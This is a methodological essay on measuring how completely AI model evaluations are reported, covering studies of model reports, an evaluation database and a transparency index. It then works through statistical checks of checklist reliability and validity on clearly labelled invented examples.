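Reed and colleagues scored every chemical and biological benchmark in the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows two of the o3 tests and the highest counts in the other two reports. The last column gives the range of completeness scores possible for each count if a partly met criterion earns half a point.

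| Report and test | Criteria at least partly met | Share | Possible completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 | 55% | 28–48% |
| Claude Opus 4, highest count | 11 of 23 | 48% | 24–41% |
| o3, long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 | 36% | 18–36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, highest count | 5 of 19 | 26% | 13–26% |

The ranges are wide because the published counts combine half points with full ones. Only eight criteria had a full mark anywhere in the three reports, so the 11 criteria that o3 met on ProtocolQA are worth between 5.5 and 9.5 points. The ranges in the top two rows overlap heavily, so it is impossible to tell from these counts alone whether OpenAI or Anthropic documented its best-reported test more fully.

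The two o3 tests differ by 19 percentage points in the share of criteria met, even though they share the marks for the five STREAM criteria that apply to a report as a whole. The highest shares for o3 and Claude Opus 4 differ by 7 points, and those for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini differ by 22. So the share varies about as much within one report as between reports, and a ranking of the companies would depend on which test the scorer picked.

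OpenAI's small lead also depends on how one omission was scored. If OpenAI had lost marks for not identifying the ProtocolQA grader, o3 would have tied with Claude Opus 4 at 11 of 23.

A report with a low total can still report a particular fact well. Google's report had the lowest total of the three. All three included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but only Google's gave labelled confidence intervals for it, which show how precise the result is. Google's report omitted the human scores, though, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's both included.

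Reed and colleagues looked only at fairly detailed reports, so their results show that STREAM scores vary even within that group. They don't show how much lower a poor report would score, or whether 26% was low for the industry. Gemini's report might have ranked well in a sample that included every developer. The scores are also old for a fast-moving field, and the researchers' impression is that reports have become more detailed over time.

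### Empty fields in a database

The Evaluation Cards survey is far larger, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks by June 4, 2026, with results from 30 organisations. Reuel and colleagues grouped these results into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, and checked whether each one came with the basic settings needed to rerun the test. These settings are the temperature and the limit on output tokens for an ordinary test, plus the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent for a test of agents.

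At least one basic field was empty in 96.5% of the combinations. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For agents, the plan and the limits were missing every time.

In these figures, Reuel and colleagues count a field as missing if the database record leaves it empty, even if the original document gives the value. Some of the missing values are public. Artificial Analysis, whose results are in the database, publishes its sampling temperatures on a separate methodology page, so software that copies only the leaderboard's scores would miss them. Google's methods document gives a cap of 100 steps for OSWorld-Verified, so developers do sometimes publish limits for agents. A missing rate of exactly 100% therefore looks more like a gap in the database than evidence that no tester reported the field. A tester who used the provider's default temperature may also have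 had no number to enter.

A team could measure the problem by drawing a random sample of records with an empty field and checking the original documents, and the methods pages they link to, for the missing fact. If it checked 100 records without a temperature and found the temperature in 30 of the originals, the estimated share of results whose sources omit it would drop from 93.9% to about 66%, with a 95% interval from roughly 57% to 73%. Without such a check, the safest reading of the 96.5% is that users of the database can rarely repeat a test from its record alone.

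The figure for benchmark documentation has a similar weakness, which can be seen from the published numbers alone. Reuel and colleagues score each benchmark on 28 fields, and the median benchmark has 3 of them (10.7%). Much of the information comes from benchmark cards, which software generates from catalogues, data repositories and papers. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a matching card.

The completeness score depends mostly on whether a benchmark has a card. Of the 118 benchmarks with results for OpenAI's GPT-5, the 64 with cards score 93% and the rest score 11%. A score of 93% means 26 of 28 fields are filled, which is probably the practical maximum because two fields are empty for every benchmark in the database.

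Two-thirds of the benchmarks have no card, so the median is the typical score of a benchmark without one. If GPT-5's benchmarks are representative, the average across the whole database would be about 38%. Adding cards for another 107 benchmarks would give half of them a card and raise the median from about 11% to about 93%, even if the benchmarks' own documentation stayed the same.

A benchmark can be well documented even when results on it are poorly reported. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, has 26 of its 28 documentation fields filled, but 98% of the 5,079 results on it lack a temperature or a token limit.

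Reuel and colleagues also found 181 cases in which more than one organisation had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of these, the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. Incomplete reporting leaves readers unable to explain such gaps, but some may come from the database itself. When the researchers checked the software that matches different names for the same model or benchmark, it was right for 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks. The largest gap they describe is between scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may not have tested the same model.

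### First-party and third-party reports

Two of the exercises suggest that developers report less than outsiders do. In the Evaluation Cards database, 180 model-benchmark pairs have results from both the developer and a third party. For these pairs, 0.0% of the basic fields are filled in the first-party records, compared with 16.6% in the third-party records.

Comparing the same models on the same benchmarks removes one source of bias, since neither side had an easier set of tests to describe. However, some results enter the database through converters that read the output of testing software, which can record settings automatically. Developers' scores probably come more often from tables in reports and blog posts. If so, the gap partly reflects how results entered the database. Even the better figure is low, at about one field in six.

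The social-impact study covers seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Its scale for most of them has four levels:

- 0 for no reported evaluation
- 1 for a vague mention, such as "we check for bias"
- 2 for a concrete result with little about the method
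- 3 for enough detail to understand the result in context.

First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party reports 2.64. Careless scoring is unlikely to explain the gap, because two people independently scored 390 items and agreed on 85.4% of them. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for reports released with models and 0.83 for later sources.

Omitted subjects count differently in the two averages, though. Every report released with a model received seven scores, including a 0 for each subject it didn't mention. Third-party sources were included only if the researchers had found an evaluation in them, so they were very unlikely to score 0, and a paper about bias wasn't marked down for leaving out carbon emissions.

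The published tables allow a rough correction. Of the 1,302 scores for reports released with models, 873 are zeros. All 1,302 average about 0.56, so the subjects that developers did mention average about 1.7. (The published average of 0.77 appears to include some fuller first-party reports from after release.) This puts the gap between developers and outsiders at roughly 0.9 points, about half the published gap.

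Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of sources. Reuel and colleagues searched for third-party papers using terms such as "bias" and "privacy", and filtered them for peer review. A peer-reviewed paper about one subject has much more room to describe its methods than a paragraph in a general model report. Papers that test many models also count many times. The third-party average covers about 2,700 scores from 231 sources, nearly 12 per source, so a few well-written papers that test many models can raise it.

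The researchers also ran a regression that adjusts for the year and the developer's type, location and openness. On six subjects, the odds of a higher score were between 9 and about 106 times lower for first-party reports than for third-party reports. The regression can't remove the effect of the zeros, because they are part of its data. For the seventh subject, the working conditions of labellers and moderators, the study has no third-party scores to compare.

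The scale also mixes the amount of testing with the quality of reporting. A developer that said it had not tested for bias would have scored 0, the same as one that said nothing about it. The researchers found no developer that had reported not testing for bias.

The date of scoring also matters, because developers' later reports tended to be more thorough than those at release. For example, OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing the model. Anyone scoring its reporting after that would have given OpenAI credit for information that early users did not have.

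### Company scores and the fall from 58 to 41

The transparency index has the widest spread of the four exercises. In 2025, the 13 companies averaged 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Without IBM, the average drops to about 36.

The average was 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has declined since then. But at least three other things changed between the two editions.

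According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, the team added indicators and raised the standard for several existing ones. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

The set of companies also changed. Four of the 13 were new to the index and had low scores: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). The nine that also appeared in 2024 averaged about 49 in 2025, so the newcomers account for part of the low overall average.

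Finally, fewer companies took part. The team invites developers to submit a report on their own practices, which can include information that was not public before. In 2024, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report then fell from 74% to 30%. Six of the scored companies did not submit a report, so the team gathered their information itself, with help from an AI agent. Five of those six scored 32 or less.

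These effects are hard to separate. Mistral, for example, submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell by 37 points. It may have become more secretive, or it may only have stopped submitting reports. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that companies score considerably higher when they prepare their own reports, so the index measures partly what companies publish and partly how willing they are to work with its scorers.

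Some of the decline is real, since AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. To measure the overall change, the team would need to score both years' documents on the same questions, with the same rules about what companies can add.

Even if the index were perfectly stable, it would be a weak measure of how well companies report evaluations, because only about ten of its 100 indicators directly concern evaluations.

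| Indicator | What the company should disclose | Related checklist field |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities evaluation | Results of capability tests, at release | Metric and score |
| Reproducibility of capabilities evaluation | Code and prompts | Prompts; configuration file |
| Train-test overlap | How far training data overlap with test questions | Contamination |
| Risks evaluation | Results of risk tests, at release | Metric and score |
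| Reproducibility of risks evaluation | Code and prompts | Prompts; configuration file |
| Pre-deployment risk evaluation | Outside bodies that tested the model before release | Evaluator |
| External risk evaluation | Parties under contract to test for risks | Evaluator |
| Mitigations efficacy | Measured effect of safeguards added in training | Safeguards |
| Reproducibility of mitigations evaluation | Code and prompts | Prompts; configuration file |
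| Risk thresholds | The thresholds themselves | Threshold |

A company could fail all ten of these indicators and still score 90. Their short definitions don't mention the number of runs or the uncertainty of a score, so a company could also pass them with results that readers can't interpret. Two further indicators ask whether companies disclose security and misuse incidents.

Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish evaluation results for both capabilities and risks. The companies disclosed much less about their methods, and often left out details an outsider would need to repeat a test. Only some let third parties test their models before release. This pattern is more useful than the total scores for drafting a checklist, since it suggests that a field recording only whether results exist would separate few of these companies.

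### Facts that nearly every source omits

On seven of the STREAM criteria, none of the three model reports earned even partial credit. Reed and colleagues highlight three of these: an example question, a full account of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic's report, for instance, gives results from a private set of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions" but no example question. Readers therefore can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan the steps of a task, so the score is hard to interpret as evidence of danger.

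None of the 13 companies in the transparency index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions in its tests. Even IBM, which scored 95 points, failed this indicator.

Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may withhold examples and elicitation details because they could help an attacker, and that elicitation details may also be commercially valuable. Both reasons are plausible, but neither justifies complete silence, since developers could provide redacted examples and attestations. Publishing one example also carries much less risk of contamination than publishing a whole test. Reporting overlap with training data is more of a practical problem, since a developer has to search its data to measure it.

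Developers may also leave out facts that would embarrass them. One employee of an AI company told Reuel and colleagues that environmental figures are often missing because companies "don't want to make themselves look bad". There is some evidence for this. The average score for environmental reporting was 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for the eleven released in the same quarter of 2025. The two groups came from different mixes of developers, so the averages alone don't prove that anyone stopped reporting. But Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models and mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent one in the study, even though it clearly knew how to report them.

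## Testing whether the scores separate sources

A field that no source satisfies, like seven of the STREAM criteria in the comparison by Reed and colleagues, doesn't help distinguish between reports. A team can use its finished scoring sheets to find which of its own fields have this problem and whether its total scores are informative. The table gives invented results for eight sources and six yes-or-no fields, where 1 means the source reports the fact.

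| Source | Model version | Elicitation | Scoring rule | Run count | Incident definition | Headline score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| G | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| H | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

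### Pass rates in the top and bottom halves

A field's discrimination index is its pass rate among sources with high total scores minus its pass rate among sources with low total scores. Here, sources A to D form the top half and E to H the bottom half.

| Field | Pass rate, top half | Pass rate, bottom half | Discrimination index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Elicitation | 75% | 0% | 0.75 |
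| Scoring rule | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Run count | 75% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Incident definition | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Headline score | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The three zeros have different causes. No source defines an incident (a floor effect) and every source gives a headline score (a ceiling effect), so neither field can separate the sources. Six of the eight sources name the model version, but those in the top half name it no more often than those in the bottom half.

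A floor or ceiling depends on the sample as much as on the field. If none of eight randomly chosen sources defines an incident, up to 31% of all sources could still define one, by the same calculation used for zero incidents in a test. A larger sample might include a few of them. The zero for the model version needs a different explanation. Whether a company names the version may depend on its habits and have little to do with how carefully it reports the rest. Coders may also have scored the field carelessly, which a low kappa would suggest.

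University of Florida's *Module 4c Difficulty and Discrimination* (2019), a guide for people who write exams, gives 0.20 as the lowest recommended discrimination index. Its example compares the top and bottom 25 of 100 students. With only four sources in each half, the index moves in steps of 0.25, so a field exceeds 0.20 if just one more source passes in the top half than in the bottom half. Even an index of 0.75 is weak evidence in a sample this small. If the three passes on elicitation were distributed at random among the eight sources, all three would be among A to D one time in 14.

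### Correlating each field with the others

The discrimination index is also inflated for every field, because each field helps determine which sources are in the top half. Without their points for elicitation, B and C would have three points each, the same as E, and the three would be tied for two places in the top half. Real Statistics' *Key Concepts* handles such ties by averaging the tied scores. With that rule, the index for elicitation drops from 0.75 to 0.42.

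A better method, which needs no halves, is to correlate each field with the total of the other fields. For a yes-or-no field, the correlation is

r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p))

where M₁ and M₀ are the average totals on the other fields for sources that pass and fail this one, s is the standard deviation of those totals, and p is the pass rate. The six sources that name the model version average 2.33 on the other five fields, and the two that don't average 3. The standard deviation is 1.118, so r = (2.33 − 3) / 1.118 × √(0.75 × 0.25), or about −0.26.

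| Field | Correlation with the full total | Correlation with the total of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 0.13 | −0.26 |
| Elicitation | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Scoring rule | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Run count | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Incident definition | Undefined | Undefined |
| Headline score | Undefined | Undefined |

The correction changes the sign of the correlation for the model version field. When the total includes the field being tested, the field is partly correlated with itself. Lertap5's *Part-whole inflation* describes this as a noticeable problem in tests of about 30 items or fewer. If six fields were uncorrelated and had equal variance, each would still have a correlation of about 0.41 with the full total.

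The last two correlations are undefined because a constant field has no variation. A team should report these fields as "nobody passed" and "everybody passed". If it entered zeros instead, readers could confuse them with the model version field's discrimination index of zero.

The test-design guidelines in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* treat a corrected correlation below 0.30 as a possible reason to remove an item, and they require removing items that hardly vary. In simulations for *Item-Score Reliability as a Selection Tool in Test Construction*, the corrected correlation was the best of the methods compared for choosing items.

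The cut-offs suit a questionnaire on anxiety, for example, where one question can replace another, but a checklist's fields are not interchangeable. A reader can't learn from a run count what the testers counted as an incident. Eight sources are also far too few for a cut-off of 0.30, since the usual approximation gives the correlation of 0.45 a 95% interval from roughly −0.4 to 0.9.

Keeping only the fields that correlate well can also make the total score worse at separating sources. *How discriminating are discriminative instruments?* (Hankins, 2008) shortened an eight-question numeracy test to the four questions that were most consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of consistency, rose from 0.76 to 0.85, but a measure of how well the scores spread people out fell from 0.92 to 0.56, probably because many people got the same score on four such similar questions.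 The selection itself may also explain part of the rise in alpha. *Alpha Inflation?* (Kopalle and Lehmann) found in simulations that selecting items this way can inflate alpha substantially, especially in small samples.

### Real differences and error in total scores

Ferguson's delta, the measure of spread Hankins uses, compares the number of pairs with different scores with the largest number possible. It is 0.80 for the eight sources. A simple count gives a similar result, since 22 of the 28 pairs (0.79) have different scores.

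Terluin, Knol and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding Ferguson's δ*, object that delta counts differences caused by measurement error as readily as real ones, and that it depends heavily on the sample. The same depression questionnaire had a delta of 0.295 among employees, most of whom scored zero, and 0.977 among patients with depressive symptoms. Both objections apply to a checklist. If coders scored sources at random, most pairs of sources would still have different totals.

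A team can split the variance in completeness scores into three parts to find out how much of the spread reflects real differences between sources. The figures below are invented and use scores from 0 to 1.

| Component | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between sources | 0.020 | 14 points |
| Differences between evaluations within a source | 0.015 | 12 points |
| Residual coding error | 0.008 | 9 points |

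The middle component is the kind of variation found within OpenAI's o3 report. Residual coding error is the disagreement that remains after adjusting for coders who are consistently strict or lenient.

Suppose that two coders each score five evaluations from every source. The team can estimate the components in three steps:

1. Subtract each coder's average from that coder's scores, then calculate the variance between the two scores for each evaluation. The average of these variances is the coding error, 0.008.
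2. Average the two coders' scores for each evaluation, and calculate the variance of these averages within each source. The result is 0.019, of which 0.008/2 is coding error. That leaves 0.015 for differences between evaluations.
3. Calculate the variance of the source averages. The result is 0.0238, of which 0.015/5 + 0.008/10 comes from the other two components. That leaves 0.020 for differences between sources.

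Reliability is the share of the variance in source averages that comes from real differences between sources:

reliability = Vs / (Vs + Ve/n + Vr/(n × m))

Reliability is Vs / (Vs + Ve/n + Vr/(nm)), where Vs, Ve and Vr are the variances for sources, evaluations and coding error, n is the number of evaluations per source, and m is the number of coders who score each evaluation. If Vs is 0.020, Ve is 0.015 and Vr is 0.008, reliability is 0.47 with one evaluation and one coder, and 0.84 with five evaluations and two coders. These values are also about the expected correlation between two teams' source averages if the teams used the same design to score different evaluations from the same sources.

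| Evaluations per source | Coders | Scoring sheets per source | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.90 |

For the same amount of work, scoring more evaluations from each source helps separate sources more than adding a second coder does. The team still needs a second coder for part of the sample, because otherwise it can't distinguish coding error from differences between evaluations. Many sources also report fewer than ten evaluations.

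### When the reliability formula is too optimistic

The formula assumes that no coder is unusually generous or harsh towards particular sources, which would be a source-by-coder interaction. A coder who knows the layout of one company's system cards, for example, might find facts there that a colleague misses. Such an interaction would add its variance divided by m to the denominator. A variance of 0.004 would lower the reliability of the large design from 0.84 to 0.78. Scoring more evaluations would not remove this error, because the same coder would be generous to the same source each time, so with two coders reliability could never exceed 0.91.

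The assumption is sometimes reasonable. Rivière, Aubin and colleagues (2019), in *A new tool for assessing short debriefings after immersive simulation*, used the same design to rate 11 medical instructors. Two raters each watched two sessions per instructor, and the estimated interaction between raters and instructors was slightly below zero, so the researchers treated it as zero. They calculated that one rater's scores would have a reliability of 0.77 with two sessions, 0.84 with three and 0.87 with four. However, both raters had helped develop the scale, and outsiders might have interpreted it less uniformly.

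The assumption is riskier when the coders are language models. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) found that AI raters differed more than human raters in how they ranked the people they scored, which made their scores less reliable. A team that uses several models as coders should estimate the interaction before relying on the formula.

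Adding evaluations doesn't always improve reliability more than adding coders. In *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments*, a study of students in clinical training, differences between raters accounted for 59% of the variance and differences between students for only 23%. Adding raters improved reliability greatly, while having the same rater watch a student again did little. Each student had a separate set of raters, so a student with three strict raters got low marks. If a checklist team divided the sources among its coders, sources assigned to strict coders would likewise get low scores.

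If every coder scores every source, a strict coder lowers all the scores equally and the ranking stays the same. Strictness still matters if the team wants to apply a pass mark, such as 80%. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* (Hass, Rivera and Silvia, 2018) reports that, with three raters and two creativity tasks, reliability was 0.65 for comparing people with one another and 0.47 for judging them against a fixed standard. The second figure was lower largely because the raters differed in severity.

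A checklist's reliability depends on the sample. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) cites a study in which essay scores from a provincial examination were less reliable for students who had learned English as a second language than for native speakers. Checklist scores would similarly be less reliable for a sample of uniformly detailed model reports. If the variance between sources were 0.005 and the other components stayed the same, the large design would have a reliability of 0.57.

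The estimate of 0.84 is also uncertain. With only eight sources, its 95% interval would run from about 0.63 to 0.96, even if the team knew the other two variances exactly.

### Which sources are distinguishable

A team can put an interval on a source's score by bootstrapping. It draws five evaluations at random from the source's five, allowing repeats, and averages their scores. It repeats this several thousand times and uses the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. Each evaluation drawn should keep its coders' scores, so that the interval includes coding error.

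With only five evaluations, the interval will typically be more than a third too narrow. If the sources vary by similar amounts, combining the information from all of them is safer. In the large design, the error variance of a source's average is 0.0038, so the standard error is 6.2 points and the 95% interval is the score plus or minus 12 points.

Suppose the totals of A to H, as percentages of six, were averages from the large design. A would have 83%, B to D 67%, E 50%, and F to H 33%. The standard error of a difference between two sources is √2 × 6.2, or 8.7 points. If the team chose in advance to compare two sources, their scores must differ by more than 1.96 × 8.7, or 17.1 points, to count as distinguishable. A's lead over B is 16.7 points, which is just too small.

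Ranking all eight sources requires a larger gap between scores, because it involves 28 pairwise comparisons. If the sources were all equally good, a 5% error rate per comparison would produce 1.4 false differences on average. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet, 2018) corrects for this with Tukey's test, a standard method for comparing many averages. For eight sources, the test replaces the multiplier of 1.96 with 3.03, so a gap must exceed 26 points.

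These comparisons also give each source a range of possible ranks. A source's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of sources distinguishably better than it, and its worst is 8 minus the number distinguishably worse.

| Source | Score | Distinguishably better sources | Distinguishably worse sources | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 83% | 0 | 4 | 1–4 |
| B, C, D | 67% | 0 | 3 | 1–5 |
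| E | 50% | 1 | 0 | 2–8 |
| F, G, H | 33% | 4 | 0 | 5–8 |

Of the 28 pairs of sources, 22 have different totals, but only 13 are distinguishable. The checklist can support the claim that A to D are better reported than F to H, but not that A is the best reported. If the same scores came from one evaluation and one coder, a pair would need a gap of more than 65 points to be distinguishable, and none would have one.

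Resampling can also produce the ranks, but the obvious method gives ranges that are too narrow when sources are nearly equal. It resamples every source, ranks the averages each time and reports the middle 95% of each source's ranks. If two sources are equally good and one happened to score higher, that one will also be ahead in most of the resamples. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) tested a method of this kind in simulations. The method's intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when there were no ties, but only 66% of the time when there were. Intervals based on pairwise tests contained the true ranks at least 98% of the time in both cases.

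*Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) avoids the problem by resampling the differences between scores. A checklist team could do this as follows:

1. Resample the evaluations within every source and recalculate all 28 differences.
2. Measure how far each difference has moved from its original value, in standard errors, and note the largest movement.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and find the value that the largest movement exceeds only 5% of the time.
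4. Treat a pair as distinguishable if its original difference is more than that many standard errors from zero.

This value is used in the same way as Tukey's 3.03 and does not require normally distributed errors. However, it works well only when each source has more than a few evaluations.

The choice of what to resample can change the result. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) found clearly separate ranks for fifteen models on the MMLU exam when it treated every combination of a question and a prompt as an independent observation. When it treated the exam's 57 subjects as the observations, the intervals overlapped, and three of the models could have been fourth. A checklist team could make the same mistake by treating each coder's judgment of each field as an independent observation. If two coders check 20 fields in each of five evaluations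 from a source, they produce 200 judgments, but those judgments describe only five evaluations.

A distinguishable difference can also be too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest choosing a margin in advance and testing whether the difference exceeds it. On a 20-field checklist, a difference of a single field would not exceed a margin of 5 points.

Even very large tests often fail to separate neighbours in a ranking. *evalci* (2026), a paper about software for comparing evaluation results, examines nine models' published scores on 14,042 MMLU questions. After correction for all 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant. A checklist team with only a few evaluations per source should expect to publish broad groups of sources rather than a numbered ranking.

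### Item response models

Totals treat all fields alike. An item response model estimates how hard each field is to satisfy and how sharply it separates sources, along with a reporting-quality score for every source. Weber, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions*, set out the common versions. In the two-parameter model, the chance that a source with quality θ passes a field is

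P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the field's difficulty and a its discrimination. At θ = b, the chance is 50%. Suppose two fields both have a difficulty of 1, but one has a discrimination of 2 and the other 0.5. As a source's quality rises from 0 to 2, its chance of passing rises from 12% to 88% on the first field but only from 38% to 62% on the second.

These estimates show where on the scale a field is useful. A hard field can separate good sources from excellent ones but not poor sources from mediocre ones, and a single discrimination index can't show this difference. The model can also place sources with different applicable fields, such as reports on agent tests and multiple-choice exams, on a common scale if enough fields apply to both.

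Hollyer, Ge and colleagues applied such a model to a similar problem in *Measuring Transparency, Again* (2024). They measured governments' openness by whether each country reported each of 228 economic and social statistics to the World Bank in a given year. The difficulty parameter accounts for some statistics being more expensive to collect or politically awkward, and the discrimination parameter gives little weight to statistics that countries omit for reasons unrelated to openness.

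The study covers 149 countries over as many as 36 years, or about 5,000 country-years. Checklist teams rarely have that much data. Weber and colleagues cite a recommended minimum of about 500 cases for the two-parameter model. In their own simulations of linked tests, samples below 100 gave inadequate estimates. With a few dozen sources, the discrimination estimates would mostly reflect chance or the analyst's starting assumptions. A field that every source passes or every source fails has no finite difficulty estimate.

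A simpler version, the Rasch model, assumes that all fields separate sources equally well and needs less data. But if the same fields apply to every source, it ranks the sources exactly as their total scores do, so a small project gains little from it.

### Consistent separation on the wrong thing

All of these calculations compare the checklist with itself. Every figure would stay the same if the six headings in the first table were replaced with six facts about page layout. *Item Analysis for Likert Type Scale Construction*, a textbook chapter, describes this as a general limitation of the approach, because researchers usually have no direct measure of the quality they want to assess and must use the items' total instead.

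Suppose that half the teams in a sample use testing software that prints the model version, settings and run count at the end of every report. Those teams would pass all three fields, even if readers couldn't understand the printout, and many of the others would fail them. The fields would correlate strongly, the totals would be reliable and the ranks stable, but the checklist would mainly show who used the software. Agreement between coders wouldn't expose the problem either. Caban makes the same point about graders who agree perfectly on conversations with an unrealistic simulated user, since their scores reliably measure the wrong thing.

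The government transparency index had a similar problem. Its first version showed a marked worldwide decline after 2005, with notable drops during the financial crisis from 2008 to 2010. The decline disappeared when Hollyer and colleagues rebuilt the index from newer data. Countries had often reported late and the World Bank had filled in the missing figures later, so the lower scores for recent years mostly reflected late reporting. Hollyer and colleagues had to drop the last five years of the newer data to limit the same effect.

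An internal test can also count against a useful field. Under the usual rules, the model version would be the first of the varying fields to be removed, because its correlation is −0.26. But buyers need to know which version the testers used. Only evidence from outside the checklist, such as expert judgement of the same sources, can show whether the problem is with the field or the total.

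## Testing whether the separation tracks good reporting

It is circular to call a source well reported because it scores well on the checklist and then trust the checklist because well-reported sources score well on it. Judging the same sources independently of the checklist can give a very different answer.

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) criticises an earlier study that counted a paper as reproducible if it had certain features, such as a description of the method. By that definition, 26% of papers were reproducible. Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers and succeeded with 162 of them, or 63.5%. The two studies covered different papers, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the 26% was based only on the papers' features, so it would have been the same whether or not anyone could reproduce them.

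No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared scores from an AI evaluation checklist with an external measure of reporting quality. McCaslin and colleagues tried STREAM on existing model reports, but only to check its wording and consistency. Reed and colleagues used their own judgment to assign scores and accept that reasonable observers could disagree with some of them. Reuel and colleagues' interviewees liked Evaluation Cards, and one called the time saved "huge", but a systematic usability test is still to come.

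The evidence comes mainly from medicine and from machine learning papers. It covers five possible yardsticks: expert rankings, groups of sources known in advance, attempts to reproduce results, readers' answers to questions, and scores on another checklist.

### Expert rankings

Experts can rank the sources, or sort them into well reported and poorly reported, without seeing the checklist or its scores. Experts asked only for a general opinion may mark down a clear account of a weak test, so it is better to ask how well they could tell from the document what the testers did and how far to trust the result.

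Experts should also not know whose report they are reading. In *Assessing the Quality of Reports of Randomized Clinical Trials*, Jadad, Moore and colleagues (1996) randomly assigned raters to read reports of pain trials either in full or with the authors, journal, date and funders removed. The blinded raters gave lower scores on average (2.3 out of 5, compared with 2.7) and agreed more closely with one another (0.76, compared with 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement). Reports on AI models are harder to disguise, because an expert may recognise a company's tests, policies or even its scores.

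Suppose experts read the eight sources from the invented table in the previous section and judge A, B, D and E to be well reported. The team can pair each of these with each of the other four and count how often the well-reported source has the higher checklist total, counting a tie as half.

| Well-reported source (total) | Against C (4) | Against F, G and H (2 each) | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (5) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
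| B (4) | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| D (4) | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| E (3) | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The wins add up to 14 out of 16, so a well-reported source has a 0.875 chance of outscoring a poorly reported one. Statisticians call this figure the area under the ROC curve. It would average 0.5 if scores were random and would be 1 if the separation were perfect.

With only eight sources, chance could produce a result as high as 0.875. Eight sources can be divided into a well-reported group of four and a poorly reported group of four in 70 ways. One of these divisions, with A, B, C and D as the well-reported group, would give 16 wins, and three, including the experts' own, would give 14. If the experts' verdicts were unrelated to the totals, the checklist would therefore do at least this well 4 times in 70, a one-sided p-value of 0.057, which is just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

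With three sources in each group, even perfect separation would give a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05. The table shows roughly how many sources a team needs for an 80% chance of a one-sided p-value below 0.05, if half the sources are well reported.

| True chance that a well-reported source outscores a poorly reported one | Sources needed |
|---|---|
| 0.875 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 34 |
| 0.70 | 52 |

These are counts of independent sources, not evaluations. A team should plan for a modest value such as 0.70, because a sample with many middling sources will be harder to separate than one with only very good and very bad ones.

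The experts' verdicts also provide an outside check on each field. The last column below repeats the discrimination index from the previous section.

| Field | Pass rate, experts' good group | Pass rate, experts' poor group | Difference | Internal index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Elicitation | 50% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Scoring rule | 100% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
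| Run count | 75% | 0% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Elicitation looked like one of the two best fields when the checklist was compared with itself, but it separates the sources much less well when they are grouped by the experts' verdicts. The whole change comes from sources C and E, which swapped groups. The team should reread both before concluding that the field is at fault. C may describe its prompts and tools in a way that satisfies the coders but confuses a reader.

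The model version field fails both tests, but experts who were asked for an overall impression may not have checked whether the tested version was the released one.

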